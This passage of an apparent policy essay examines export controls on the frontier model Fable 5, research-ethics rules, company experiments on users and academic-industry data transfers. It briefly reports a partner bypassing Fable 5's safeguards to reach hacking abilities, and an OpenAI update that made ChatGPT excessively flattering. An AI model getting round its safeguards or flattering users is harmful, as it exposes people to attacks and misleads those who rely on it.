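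The critics' case is weaker when applied to some of Anthropic's employees. A researcher who works directly with the weights has access to the entire model, and Harvard Law Review accepts that this is probably a release of technology. Lutnick's order might therefore have been easier to defend legally for a foreign engineer with such access in San Francisco than for a customer in Berlin. An employee who only used Fable 5 through a chat window would be in much the same position as the customer.

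Anthropic might also have argued that a model available to the general public counts as published, but this seems doubtful. The public could use Fable 5 but couldn't copy it or pass it on, and it would be odd for the company to benefit from an exemption for published material when it took great care to keep that material secret.

### The case for the order

Officials believed the danger was urgent. Rozenshtein summarises the administration's version of events, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. In that version, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to serious hacking abilities. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

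Anthropic disputed that the weakness was serious. It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow method that found minor, previously known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. In its view, a standard that required recalling Fable 5 would stop every frontier lab from releasing anything.

Kessler denied that the decision came from a company's complaint. He told the House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The government can make such evaluations through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it published no assessment that would let outsiders judge between the two accounts.

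The disagreement was partly about whether to control only models that give an adversary something new or any model with a dangerous ability, a distinction Hoefer (2026) draws in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Anthropic's defence assumed the first approach, since it stressed that other models could do the same. But a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. Hoefer considers this argument harder to dismiss than critics admit.

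This is a serious argument for giving the government some power to stop a release quickly, which Anthropic accepts it should have, but it is a less convincing defence of this order. If the ability itself was the danger, the department should have looked at every model that had it, and there is no public sign that it sent the same letter to another lab. The rule against foreign use was also an indirect way to deal with unsafe software, because an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness.

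Hoefer also mentions reporting that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That fear would explain the reference to military intelligence better than the weakness in Fable 5 does, but the reporting had a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

### The lawsuit, the bill and the November rule

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the department's powers and asked the judge to set it aside. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, confirms that the case ended once Anthropic restored international access.

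Congress could settle the main question by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by late June, when FDD Action was still urging support for it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

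Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power the agency already had. The bill is suggestive but not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about what existing law allows. The bill's Senate sponsors said only that the existing Act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

Even if the bill passed, it might not settle how export controls apply to AI models. Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they can't buy, and someone who asks a chatbot a question is not renting infrastructure in any ordinary sense. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure as too narrow even to stop those chip rentals.

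BIS has acted on the rental of chips without waiting for the Senate. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, other countries under an American arms embargo, or Macau. A data centre that already serves such companies has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue.

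The rule controls the shipment and use of the chips, so BIS did not have to declare remote access an export. According to Wiley, the rule narrows the agency's old position without entirely overturning it. The rule contains no provision on when foreigners may use an American company's model.

The same rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show online shoppers, because BIS considers them less of a threat. The exemption is based on what the computing power can do, so a plainly commercial activity qualifies.

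The November rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this removed the classification for model weights. The control list now has no entry specifically for frontier model weights, but the government has shown that it can impose a licence requirement on a named model in an afternoon. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the voluntary process for sharing models before release.

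### Model M's foreign researchers

Suppose that the researchers who start using Model M in California in March include a French citizen and a Chinese citizen, both on temporary work visas, and a second Chinese citizen with an American green card. The deemed export rule doesn't apply to the green card holder. For the other two, how the current rules would treat their work depends on what they can see, as described below.

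If researchers only ask Model M to write training code, the lab has a good argument that it hasn't released the model to them. But if Model M explains a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese researcher, the lab may need a licence to share that information, just as it might if a colleague explained the process.

If the researchers can copy or alter the weights, the lab has probably released technology to them. The lab would not normally need a licence, because the control list has no entry for the weights. The same is probably true of ordinary training code. Confidential design data from the lab's chip supplier is riskier, since it may be on the list, and the fundamental research exclusion wouldn't cover it even if the researchers were using it for an experiment they planned to publish.

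The exclusion does help with the June paper, because it lets the two researchers discuss in March the findings that the lab intends to publish in it. If the lab decides in May to cut a training method from the draft for commercial reasons, the exclusion stops covering that method. This doesn't affect what the researchers have already learned, but the lab might need a licence to tell them more if the method were ever controlled.

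Copying the weights to a server in Ireland for the Dublin office would be an ordinary export, although again probably one that needs no licence. If the Irish staff instead used Model M on a server in California, the advisory opinions suggest that nothing would be exported. Under the EU AI Act, however, that use might be enough to put the model on the European market.

This would change if the Commerce Department sent the lab a letter like the one Anthropic received. The French and Chinese researchers and the Dublin staff would all need a licence to keep using Model M. The lab could keep its American researchers working, because an employer can check its staff's nationality much more easily than a chatbot company can check its customers'. It could challenge the letter in court by arguing that use isn't export, but arguing that the people affected were doing research wouldn't help.

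## Research on people: clinical rules and tests on users

Export law gives a frontier lab a reason to call its work research, because the label can remove a duty, but in experiments on people the label usually adds duties. An American university researcher whose study of people is federally funded may need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks and checks how the researcher will ask for consent. A company testing its own product usually doesn't need this approval.

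### Practice and research

The American rules came out of medical abuses. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed poor Black men with syphilis for four decades and withheld effective treatment from them. Newspapers exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress set up a commission to write ethical principles for research and define the boundary between research and routine medicine. The commission drew that boundary in *The Belmont Report*, which the department now called Health and Human Services (HHS) published in 1979.

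The commission defined practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client", with a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", such as a theory or a general principle. A doctor who chooses an antibiotic for a patient is practising medicine, but one who assigns patients to two antibiotics by coin toss, to learn which works better, is doing research, even though every patient gets an antibiotic. Patients normally assume that their doctor is thinking only of them, but in a study the doctor also wants to answer the research question.

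The commission knew that research and treatment often occur together, so it said that an activity with any element of research should undergo review. It didn't count novelty alone as research. A surgeon doesn't need review just because an operation is radically new, although the commission wanted doctors to study such innovations formally at an early stage. A doctor could therefore change every patient's treatment on a hunch without review, but might need a committee's permission to study whether the change had helped.

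Beauchamp and Saghai (2012) call this a "segregation model" in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*. Beauchamp had helped draft the report while on the commission's staff.

A company's product test fits neither category well. It isn't practice, because the company doesn't act solely for the user's benefit, and it may not be research, because it may not aim at general knowledge. The commission wasn't thinking of such cases, and it declined in a footnote to make policy on social experimentation. The gap matters because a patient outside a study still has a doctor with professional duties, while a chatbot user outside one has only consumer law, data protection law and the company's terms of service.

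### Who needs a review board

Federal agencies turned these principles into the Common Rule in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). A review board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The board checks that researchers have minimised the risks, chosen participants fairly and arranged for informed consent. It can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver wouldn't harm participants' rights and the study would be impracticable without it.

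The federal regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it normally doesn't apply to product tests that a company pays for itself. Some universities have promised to treat all their research alike, whoever funds it, and HHS advises researchers to check their institution's written assurance to find out what the rules cover. Maryland goes further than most states, with a law that extends the federal standards to all research on people there.

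A company can also argue that a test on its users isn't research under the Common Rule, which defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It can say, for example, that it ran the test only to decide which button to put on its website.

That argument is weaker than it looks for AI. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS on research protections, considered a similar claim about collecting data to train or validate an algorithm. It accepted the claim only where the developer would apply the algorithm solely to the original data. A tool for a wider population is like a diagnostic test, which its makers develop on some people and then use on others, and SACHRP thought the two should have the same oversight. A lab that tests a model on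 1% of its users also wants to draw a conclusion about the other 99%. If SACHRP's reasoning extends to such tests, many of them are research, and only the funding rule keeps them outside the regulations.

Even federally funded AI researchers often face few requirements. Many use existing data, and the Common Rule exempts such research if the data are publicly available or if the researchers record them in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone. SACHRP concluded that much AI research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". Four years later, the Congressional Research Service still listed it as an open question for policymakers whether the protections suffice when researchers build AI from private information.

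Review boards also have a narrow job, because under the regulation they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could consider whether a chatbot might distress the participants, but not whether the chatbot's release might later put them out of work. Requiring frontier labs to set up review boards would therefore do little about the largest risks of their models.

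AI researchers don't seem to have filled these gaps voluntarily. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to check papers from two major AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. About 9% of the papers collected original data from people. Of those, roughly 26% reported independent ethical review and 18% reported consent. The review rate was 54% at one conference and 10% at the other, so local expectations probably matter a lot. Some researchers may have had a review without mentioning it. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, notes that companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, which could discourage them from reporting harm.

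### The Keystone project

The best-known failure of the line between research and practice concerned catheters. Intensive care patients often have a tube in a large vein, and bacteria that enter along it can kill them. Pronovost, Needham and Berenholtz (2006), in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*, reported on the Keystone project, in which 103 intensive care units in Michigan took part. Staff followed five practices that earlier studies had already supported:

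- washing their hands
- covering the patient and themselves with sterile barriers while inserting the tube
- cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant
- avoiding the vein in the groin where possible
- removing tubes that the patient no longer needed

A checklist helped staff to remember the steps. The team compared infection rates before the project, during it and up to 18 months afterwards.

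Infections in the median unit fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a catheter) to zero within three months, according to a federal summary, *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4, a drop of 82%, although the summary gives the reduction as 66%, the estimate from the paper's statistical model. The project had no randomised comparison group, so other changes in the hospitals may explain part of the fall.

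A review board at Johns Hopkins University, where Peter Pronovost worked, had decided that the project didn't need full review. After a complaint, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the Common Rule, found in 2007 that the project was research on human subjects. A federal agency had funded it, and the team had introduced a change and systematically measured the effects. The researchers should therefore have obtained proper review, and either the patients' consent or a waiver. The team stopped collecting data.

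Critics, including the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande in the *New York Times*, attacked the decision. In February 2008, OHRP announced that the Michigan hospitals could keep using the checklist without a review board's approval because they were now using it only for clinical purposes. OHRP also said that the original study would probably have qualified for a faster review and a waiver of consent, but it didn't withdraw its view that the first phase had been research.

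OHRP's reading of the regulation was reasonable, and a quick review would have been a small burden on the team. Still, any hospital could have ordered its staff to follow the same five steps without asking anyone. The team needed review because it planned to study whether the steps worked, which added almost nothing to the patients' risk. According to PSNet, a federal patient-safety site, the project popularised checklists and caused controversy over how quality improvement relates to research.

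### Learning health systems

In 2013 the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Nancy Kass, with colleagues who included Pronovost and Beauchamp, proposed that oversight should no longer depend on the distinction. They wanted a "learning health care system", in which hospitals constantly study and improve their ordinary care. The amount of review would depend on how an activity affected patients, including whether it exposed them to extra risk or gave them worse care than they would otherwise have had. A project like Keystone would need little review. A surgeon's risky new operation might need more than it does today, even if the surgeon didn't plan to publish.

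The proposal included seven moral obligations, most of them for doctors and hospitals. One was for patients, who would have a duty to contribute to learning because they benefit from what hospitals have learned from other patients.

Its critics worry that comparing two accepted treatments can carry unexpected risks. The SUPPORT trial, published in 2010, is one example. Researchers randomly assigned about 1,300 very premature babies to a lower or higher range of blood oxygen, both within the limits hospitals already used. In the lower group, 19.9% of the babies died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher group, but severe eye disease was about twice as common among survivors in the higher group. In 2013 OHRP criticised the consent forms for failing to explain these possible risks to parents. Many doctors and ethicists objected because the babies might have received either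 level in ordinary care, and OHRP suspended its action against the researchers.

Faden and colleagues can answer that their approach would still require consent when the choice of treatment might matter a great deal to patients. But someone has to decide in advance which choices might matter that much, and a hospital that wants the results isn't neutral.

A "learning" frontier lab would find the same freedom harder to justify. Patients arguably owe something to a health system that shares its discoveries with everyone, but that argument hardly applies to customers of a company that keeps the results to itself. Unlike a doctor, the company also has no duty to put its customers first.

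### How drug law separates trials from sales

Drug regulators avoid much of this difficulty because their rules depend on the product. An American company that wants to give an unapproved drug to a person must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. It makes no difference that the company is paying for the trial or hopes to make money. The FDA has its own requirements for consent and review boards, and a federally funded drug trial may have to meet both these and the rules for federally funded research. The agency proposed changes in September 2022 to bring the two sets of rules closer together but has not finalised them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

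Trials then usually go through three phases, with researchers exposing more people to the drug only after learning from a smaller group. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests safety and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 tests it on up to a few hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 may involve several thousand and tests whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

The law also keeps companies from running a trial as a business. Under section 312.7 of the FDA's regulations, a company may not "commercially distribute or test market" an investigational drug or promote it as safe or effective. It may not prolong a study once it has enough data to apply for approval, and it normally needs the FDA's permission to charge participants for the drug.

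OpenAI first released Operator as a "research preview" for customers paying $200 a month. If Operator had been a drug, that release would have broken several of these rules. The rules don't settle whether AI should have phased approval of this kind, but they do show that a legislator can regulate commercial research heavily without deciding whether it is research or commerce. The FDA needs to know only whether the drug has approval and whether someone is about to take it.

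Medicine can draw a line between research and practice because approval is a clear event, but the line is incomplete. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one condition, doctors can generally prescribe it for others without running a trial, and the law treats that as practice.

### Facebook's news feed experiment

Technology companies had been running randomised tests for years before most of their users noticed. In June 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers associated with Cornell University, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that made the practice notorious.

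For one week in January 2012, Facebook's software hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some people saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, others saw fewer negative ones, and comparison groups had posts hidden at random. The researchers wanted to know whether emotions spread through a network without face-to-face contact. They found a tiny effect, which Kramer, one of the researchers, later put at about one fewer emotional word per thousand in what people wrote over the following week.

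None of the users had agreed to this particular experiment. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but the policy didn't mention research until Facebook added the word four months after the experiment.

Cornell said its review board hadn't examined the study because the board had concluded that Hancock wasn't directly engaged in research on human subjects. Facebook had conducted the experiment independently, Cornell said, and Hancock had seen only the results, never data that identified individual users. That reading of the rules was defensible but uncomfortable, because the paper credited all three authors, including Hancock, with designing the research. By the same reasoning, an academic could help plan an experiment that a university board would want to examine, and avoid review by letting the company run it.

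Cornell's first announcement named the Army Research Office among the study's funders. Army funding would have raised the question of whether the Common Rule applied, but the university then corrected the announcement and said the study had received no outside funding.

In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern. Its editor-in-chief acknowledged that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but worried that Facebook's practices were "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent". The journal did not retract the paper. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, and several colleagues warned in *Nature* that an excessive reaction would drive such experiments underground. Facebook continued experimenting, but later that year it announced an internal review process for sensitive research.

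The journal learned of the experiment only because Facebook chose to publish it. The company could have run the same test to increase the time people spent on the site, kept the results private, and never faced an editor's questions about consent.

### OpenAI, MIT and two kinds of study

OpenAI took more care in 2025, at least in one half of a project on how ChatGPT affects people's emotions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes that half, a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

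A review board approved the trial, and participants gave explicit consent and received $100 for finishing. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 completed it.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to chat, so this doesn't prove that chatting caused the difference. The researchers did assign the voices at random. At typical levels of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but these advantages faded with heavier use. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season might explain the fall, because they had no group without a chatbot.

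The other half was OpenAI's analysis of how people used ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched conversations for signs of emotional engagement, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot using a pet name. Automated classifiers scanned the chats, so no employee saw them. The team also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months and collected 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey on the website. Most people showed few emotional signs, but a small group showed them in a large share of their chats.

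OpenAI's two accounts of this work seem to disagree about its size. Phang and colleagues counted over 3 million conversations, while the public announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), mentioned "nearly 40 million" interactions. The figures count different things:

| Part of the project | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Conversations | 31,857 |
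| Trial | Messages | Over 300,000 |
| Platform analysis | Conversations | Over 3 million |
| Platform analysis | Automated classifications | About 36 million |
| Platform analysis, as announced | "Interactions" | Nearly 40 million |

OpenAI doesn't define "interaction". Its figure of 40 million may be the number of classifications, rounded up, since the classifiers made about 12 judgements on each of the 3 million conversations. Or it may be the number of messages, which would average about 13 per conversation, not far from the trial's average of nine or ten. Either way, the announcement and the report describe the same chats.

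The difference in ethical review matters more. Both documents report review board approval only for the trial. For the platform analysis, Phang and colleagues say they followed OpenAI's policy on user data and describe safeguards such as storing only the classifiers' labels. They don't mention an outside ethics review or specific consent from the people whose chats they analysed. OpenAI staff did this analysis, and the MIT researchers advised on the survey questions.

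OpenAI's analysis of existing chats was less intrusive than Facebook's experiment because it didn't change what anyone saw, but it might not have qualified automatically for an exemption under the Common Rule. The exemption for existing private data generally requires researchers to record the data without identifiers that link to people. OpenAI used internal account identifiers to follow users over time and match their chats to their survey answers. A review board could well have approved the work with a waiver of consent, but OpenAI had no need to ask one, since nothing indicates that the analysis had federal funding. OpenAI's data protection duties for the chats were separate from these rules.

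Phang and colleagues set a stricter standard for experiments, writing that platform users should be informed about any experiment on emotional well-being and should opt in. A month later, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it began to withdraw the update within days. The company had first tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Whether that test broke the paper's standard depends on what counts as an experiment on well-being. OpenAI meant to improve its product, but the test changed how a chatbot behaved towards people who may have been confiding in it.

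Linnet Taylor argues more broadly, in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), that companies that release software in "continual beta" turn the public into a laboratory population, and that generative AI is an extreme case. Taylor is right that people often can't tell when they are part of a test. But if every release of imperfect software is an experiment, review boards would have to approve nearly all of the industry's work, including urgent corrections. A workable rule would have to pick out the tests that put people at unusual risk.

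### Whether people object too much to experiments

Meyer has argued that the public's suspicion of such tests is partly a mistake, which she called the "A/B illusion". A company can usually impose either policy A or policy B on everyone without asking. If both are acceptable, it seems odd to object when the company gives A to half its customers and B to the other half to find out which is better. Those who get the worse policy are no worse off than if the company had chosen it for everyone.

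In 2019 Meyer and colleagues reported on 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, that tested whether people think this way. The scenarios covered nine areas, including healthcare, self-driving cars and poverty reduction. In one, modelled on the catheter problem, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of the safety steps. The director either prints them on the doctors' badges, hangs a poster in each room, or randomly assigns patients to one or the other and compares the results. In the basic design, each participant read one version and rated the director's decision on a five-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate.

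People often rated an experiment comparing two policies as less appropriate than adopting either policy for everyone. The effect was about as strong among people with more education and among relevant professionals, and it persisted when there was no reason to prefer one policy to the other. Some participants seemed to think that an experiment needs consent while a universal policy doesn't, and others that experts should already know which policy is better. No single explanation accounted for the whole effect.

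Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn offered a less surprising explanation, that people judge an experiment by the policy in it they like least. Suppose half the participants dislike badges and the other half dislike posters. Each policy gets a middling average rating, but everybody dislikes one part of the experiment, so the experiment gets a lower average than either policy even if nobody objects to experiments as such. Studies in which each person rates only one option can't rule this out. Meyer and colleagues replied with results from people who had rated all the options. In some scenarios, these participants rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. So there seems to be a real aversion to experiments, but it probably doesn't explain every case.

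These studies measure opinions, so they can't show that an experiment is ethical. The argument works only if the company could acceptably impose either version on everyone. That was true of the badge and the poster, but it is doubtful for Facebook's experiment, since few users would have accepted a permanent policy of hiding their friends' happy posts. In the SUPPORT trial, doctors accepted both oxygen levels, but parents still had good reason to want to know that the choice might affect whether their child lived.

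The argument is more persuasive as a criticism of the rules than as a defence of the companies. If a chatbot's new personality might harm lonely users, the company should have to consider that risk at least as carefully before releasing the personality to everyone as before testing it on a few. Rules that apply only to research require more care before the test than before the release, which penalises companies that try to find out whether the personality is harmful.

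### Model M's May test

In May, Model M's lab gives two versions of the model to 1% of its users. The lab pays for the test itself, so the Common Rule doesn't apply, and the lab needs neither a review board nor the users' consent to take part in research. If the lab had planned from the start to report the results in its June paper, it would be hard to deny that the test was designed to produce general knowledge, but the Common Rule still wouldn't cover the test because of how it was funded.

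A few changes would bring in outside scrutiny. A federal grant would probably make the Common Rule apply. If a university professor helped, the university would have to decide whether the professor was engaged in research on human subjects. It might decide, as Cornell did, that someone who saw only the combined results was not. Users in Maryland might be able to rely on the state's law. A scientific journal might ask about consent, though the lab could avoid that by publishing on its own website. If the lab offered Model M as a treatment for depression, the FDA might regulate the model as a medical device and require review of the test, whoever paid for it.

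If the lab had a federal grant, it would need a review board's approval for the May test, and probably a waiver of consent. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments on behaviour, but only if the participants are adults who agree beforehand, and the people in the May test don't know about it. The board would have little reason to refuse if the two versions differed only in how they laid out their answers.

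A board might hesitate if one version of the model were much warmer and did more to keep people talking. The MIT trial found no simple link between an engaging personality and harm, but it did find worse outcomes among the heaviest users, and it tested only adult volunteers. The board could reasonably ask the lab to limit the test to adults who opt in, and to stop it if people seemed to be growing dependent on the model.

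The lab could also skip the test and give the warmer version to every customer in July. Even with the grant, that wouldn't normally count as research, and no board would have to approve it.

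## When university or hospital research becomes a company's product

Cornell's review board did not review Facebook's emotion experiment because the company had run it. In other cases, research begins under the rules of a university or hospital and ends up in a company's product. Data, people, inventions and reputation can all pass to the company, and institutions rely on different safeguards for each.

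| What crosses | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A hospital sends patient records to a software company | A contract limiting their use, backed by data protection law |
| People | Uber hired about 40 staff from a Carnegie Mellon robotics centre in 2015 | Conflict-of-interest rules, mostly for people who keep a foot in both places |
| Inventions | Stanford licensed Google's first search patent to the company for shares, which it later sold for $336 million | Licence terms, and limits on researchers' financial stakes |
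| Reputation | A company quotes academics' findings about its product | The academics' right to publish bad results too |

Ethics review can affect all of these, but a committee normally looks at a project before it starts, and the commercial use may come years later.

### Kogan's Facebook app

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook app for his laboratory's research on well-being. People who logged in shared parts of their own profiles and, where privacy settings allowed, parts of their friends'. Under the app's terms, the data was for academic purposes.

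In early 2014 a political consultancy, SCL Elections, and its affiliate Cambridge Analytica wanted personality profiles of American voters. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that the Facebook pages people "liked" could predict their personalities. Kogan, who was also a researcher at the university, set up a company called Global Science Research (GSR) with a colleague to supply the profiles.

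His old app was so useful because it could still collect data about users' friends, according to *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, an opinion by Commissioner Phillips of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In April 2014 Facebook had announced that new apps could no longer collect this data, but it gave existing apps another year. By repurposing the laboratory's app, GSR got access that a new company couldn't have had. The FTC took these facts as undisputed because Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, didn't contest the case.

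In *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), his statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Kogan said that GSR renamed the app and removed the references to academic use and the university. The new terms let GSR sell the data. Kogan said that SCL received none of the data collected by the laboratory's version. If so, the company got no research data at this stage, but it did get an app with old privileges, along with Kogan's expertise and academic credentials.

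About half the people who took GSR's paid survey at first refused to share their Facebook data. GSR then promised that its app would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but the app still collected the ID numbers that link to their profiles. It gathered data on roughly 250,000 to 270,000 American users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. SCL and Cambridge Analytica paid the project's costs of more than $500,000. Kogan testified that about 30 million profiles went to SCL, and that they had almost no chance of helping a political campaign. He may be right, but that does not justify how he took people's data.

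Cambridge's ethics committees had reviewed Kogan's academic work, but GSR was outside their jurisdiction. When a complaint arrived in 2015, the university replied that the data gathering was "not undertaken at the University of Cambridge", according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal 'inadequate'*. The same year, a university ethics committee refused to let Kogan use GSR's data for academic research. The review worked as intended, but it covered only the academic project and came after the company had collected the data.

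The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took no enforcement action against the university because the university wasn't legally responsible for the data. But the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) made 42 recommendations after an audit of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre. Academics there could share datasets, premises and students with their private companies, and the university had deliberately left research data off its register of the information it held. The ICO suspected such problems were widespread in British universities. ICO (2020) reported that staff at Cambridge and the University of Toronto also appeared to have received data, though investigators couldn't always trace it to Kogan's app.

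Facebook demanded in December 2015 that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan and SCL certified that they had done so, but the FTC found that other people or organisations still had some of it. The FTC's settlements with Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive required them to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The requirement to destroy algorithms matters more for AI, because a trained model can keep much of the value of its training data after the developer deletes that data.

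### The Royal Free's patient records

Kogan stopped calling his work research when he went into business. The Royal Free London hospital trust and DeepMind described their project as direct care from the start, avoiding the research label because it brings extra duties in British hospitals. Staff can rely on implied consent to share identifiable records with those treating a patient, but researchers need the patient's explicit consent or special approval, which they can seek under section 251 of the National Health Service Act.

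In autumn 2015 the trust began sending DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients without telling the patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. The company said Streams used a standard National Health Service formula and no AI. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) found that the contract allowed much more, including detection and diagnosis "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". A non-binding memorandum a few months later envisaged still wider projects. The trust hoped to gain prestige, while DeepMind wanted a place to test products and, above all, data for machine-learning research.

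Powles and Hodson also doubted that DeepMind could be caring for everyone in the dataset. The hospital put the rate of kidney injury at about one in six inpatients. The records went back five years and included people who had never had the relevant blood test. An alert system has to monitor people before anyone knows they are ill, which explains some of this breadth, but not the records of patients who had left and never come back.

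The National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health data in England, concluded in *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016) that implied consent for direct care wasn't an appropriate basis for sharing the data, because doctors were still testing Streams and not yet treating anyone with it.

In July 2017 the regulator, the ICO, announced in *Royal Free* (2017) that the trust had broken data protection law and that patients wouldn't reasonably have expected this use of their records. The ICO didn't fine the trust but asked it to commit to changes. It treated DeepMind as a contractor acting on the trust's instructions, so the finding was against the trust. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, still accepted some blame on DeepMind's behalf. They admitted that the company had thought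 too much about what doctors wanted and too little about patients ("We got that wrong"), and noted that a much more detailed contract had replaced the first one in 2016.

As part of its commitments, the trust commissioned an audit from the law firm Linklaters, which concluded in 2018 that testing could count as direct care and that the trust hadn't breached confidentiality. Its test for confidentiality was whether sharing the records would trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience. The National Data Guardian (2018) rejected both conclusions, arguing that patients' expectations are what matter and that testing a system is separate from using it. This seems right, because if an intention to treat people later made testing part of their care, almost all medical product development would count as direct care.

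DeepMind knew how to get approval for research. In November 2015 an ethics committee approved its separate plan to predict kidney injury with machine learning, though the company didn't pursue it. The Court of Appeal recorded this in *Prismall v Google* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024), its judgment on a later claim by a patient, Andrew Prismall, who sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The court also noted that the trust hadn't used section 251.

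Prismall lost because his type of claim required everyone in the group to have a realistic chance of winning, including someone whose record contained only trivial details of a visit they had already made public. The judges stressed that they weren't deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. They also didn't decide how many patients' records DeepMind had used in testing. Google's witness said 200 to 300, while Prismall's lawyers argued that it was all 1.6 million.

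Suleyman and King reported that Streams was saving nurses up to two hours a day, but the trust stopped using it for kidney injury in 2019 and gave it up completely by January 2023. A later study, *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*, needed no patient consent because a university office had classed it as "service evaluation", a category separate from both care and research. By the time the study was published, the Streams team was moving to Google.

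### Jesse Gelsinger

Everyone agreed that the experiment that killed Jesse Gelsinger was research. He was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, which he mostly controlled with drugs and diet. In September 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania trial that tested the safety of a gene therapy and wasn't expected to benefit him. Doctors infused a modified virus into the artery supplying his liver, and he died four days later from a massive immune reaction.

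James Wilson, whose research made the trial possible, had co-founded Genovo, a company with the right to market his discoveries. Steinbrook describes the financial ties in *The Gelsinger Case*. Genovo gave Wilson's institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his family owned 30% of Genovo's shares, and the university owned 3.2%. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson received shares valued at about $13.5 million, though he maintains that he made much less, and the university received shares worth about $1.4 million.

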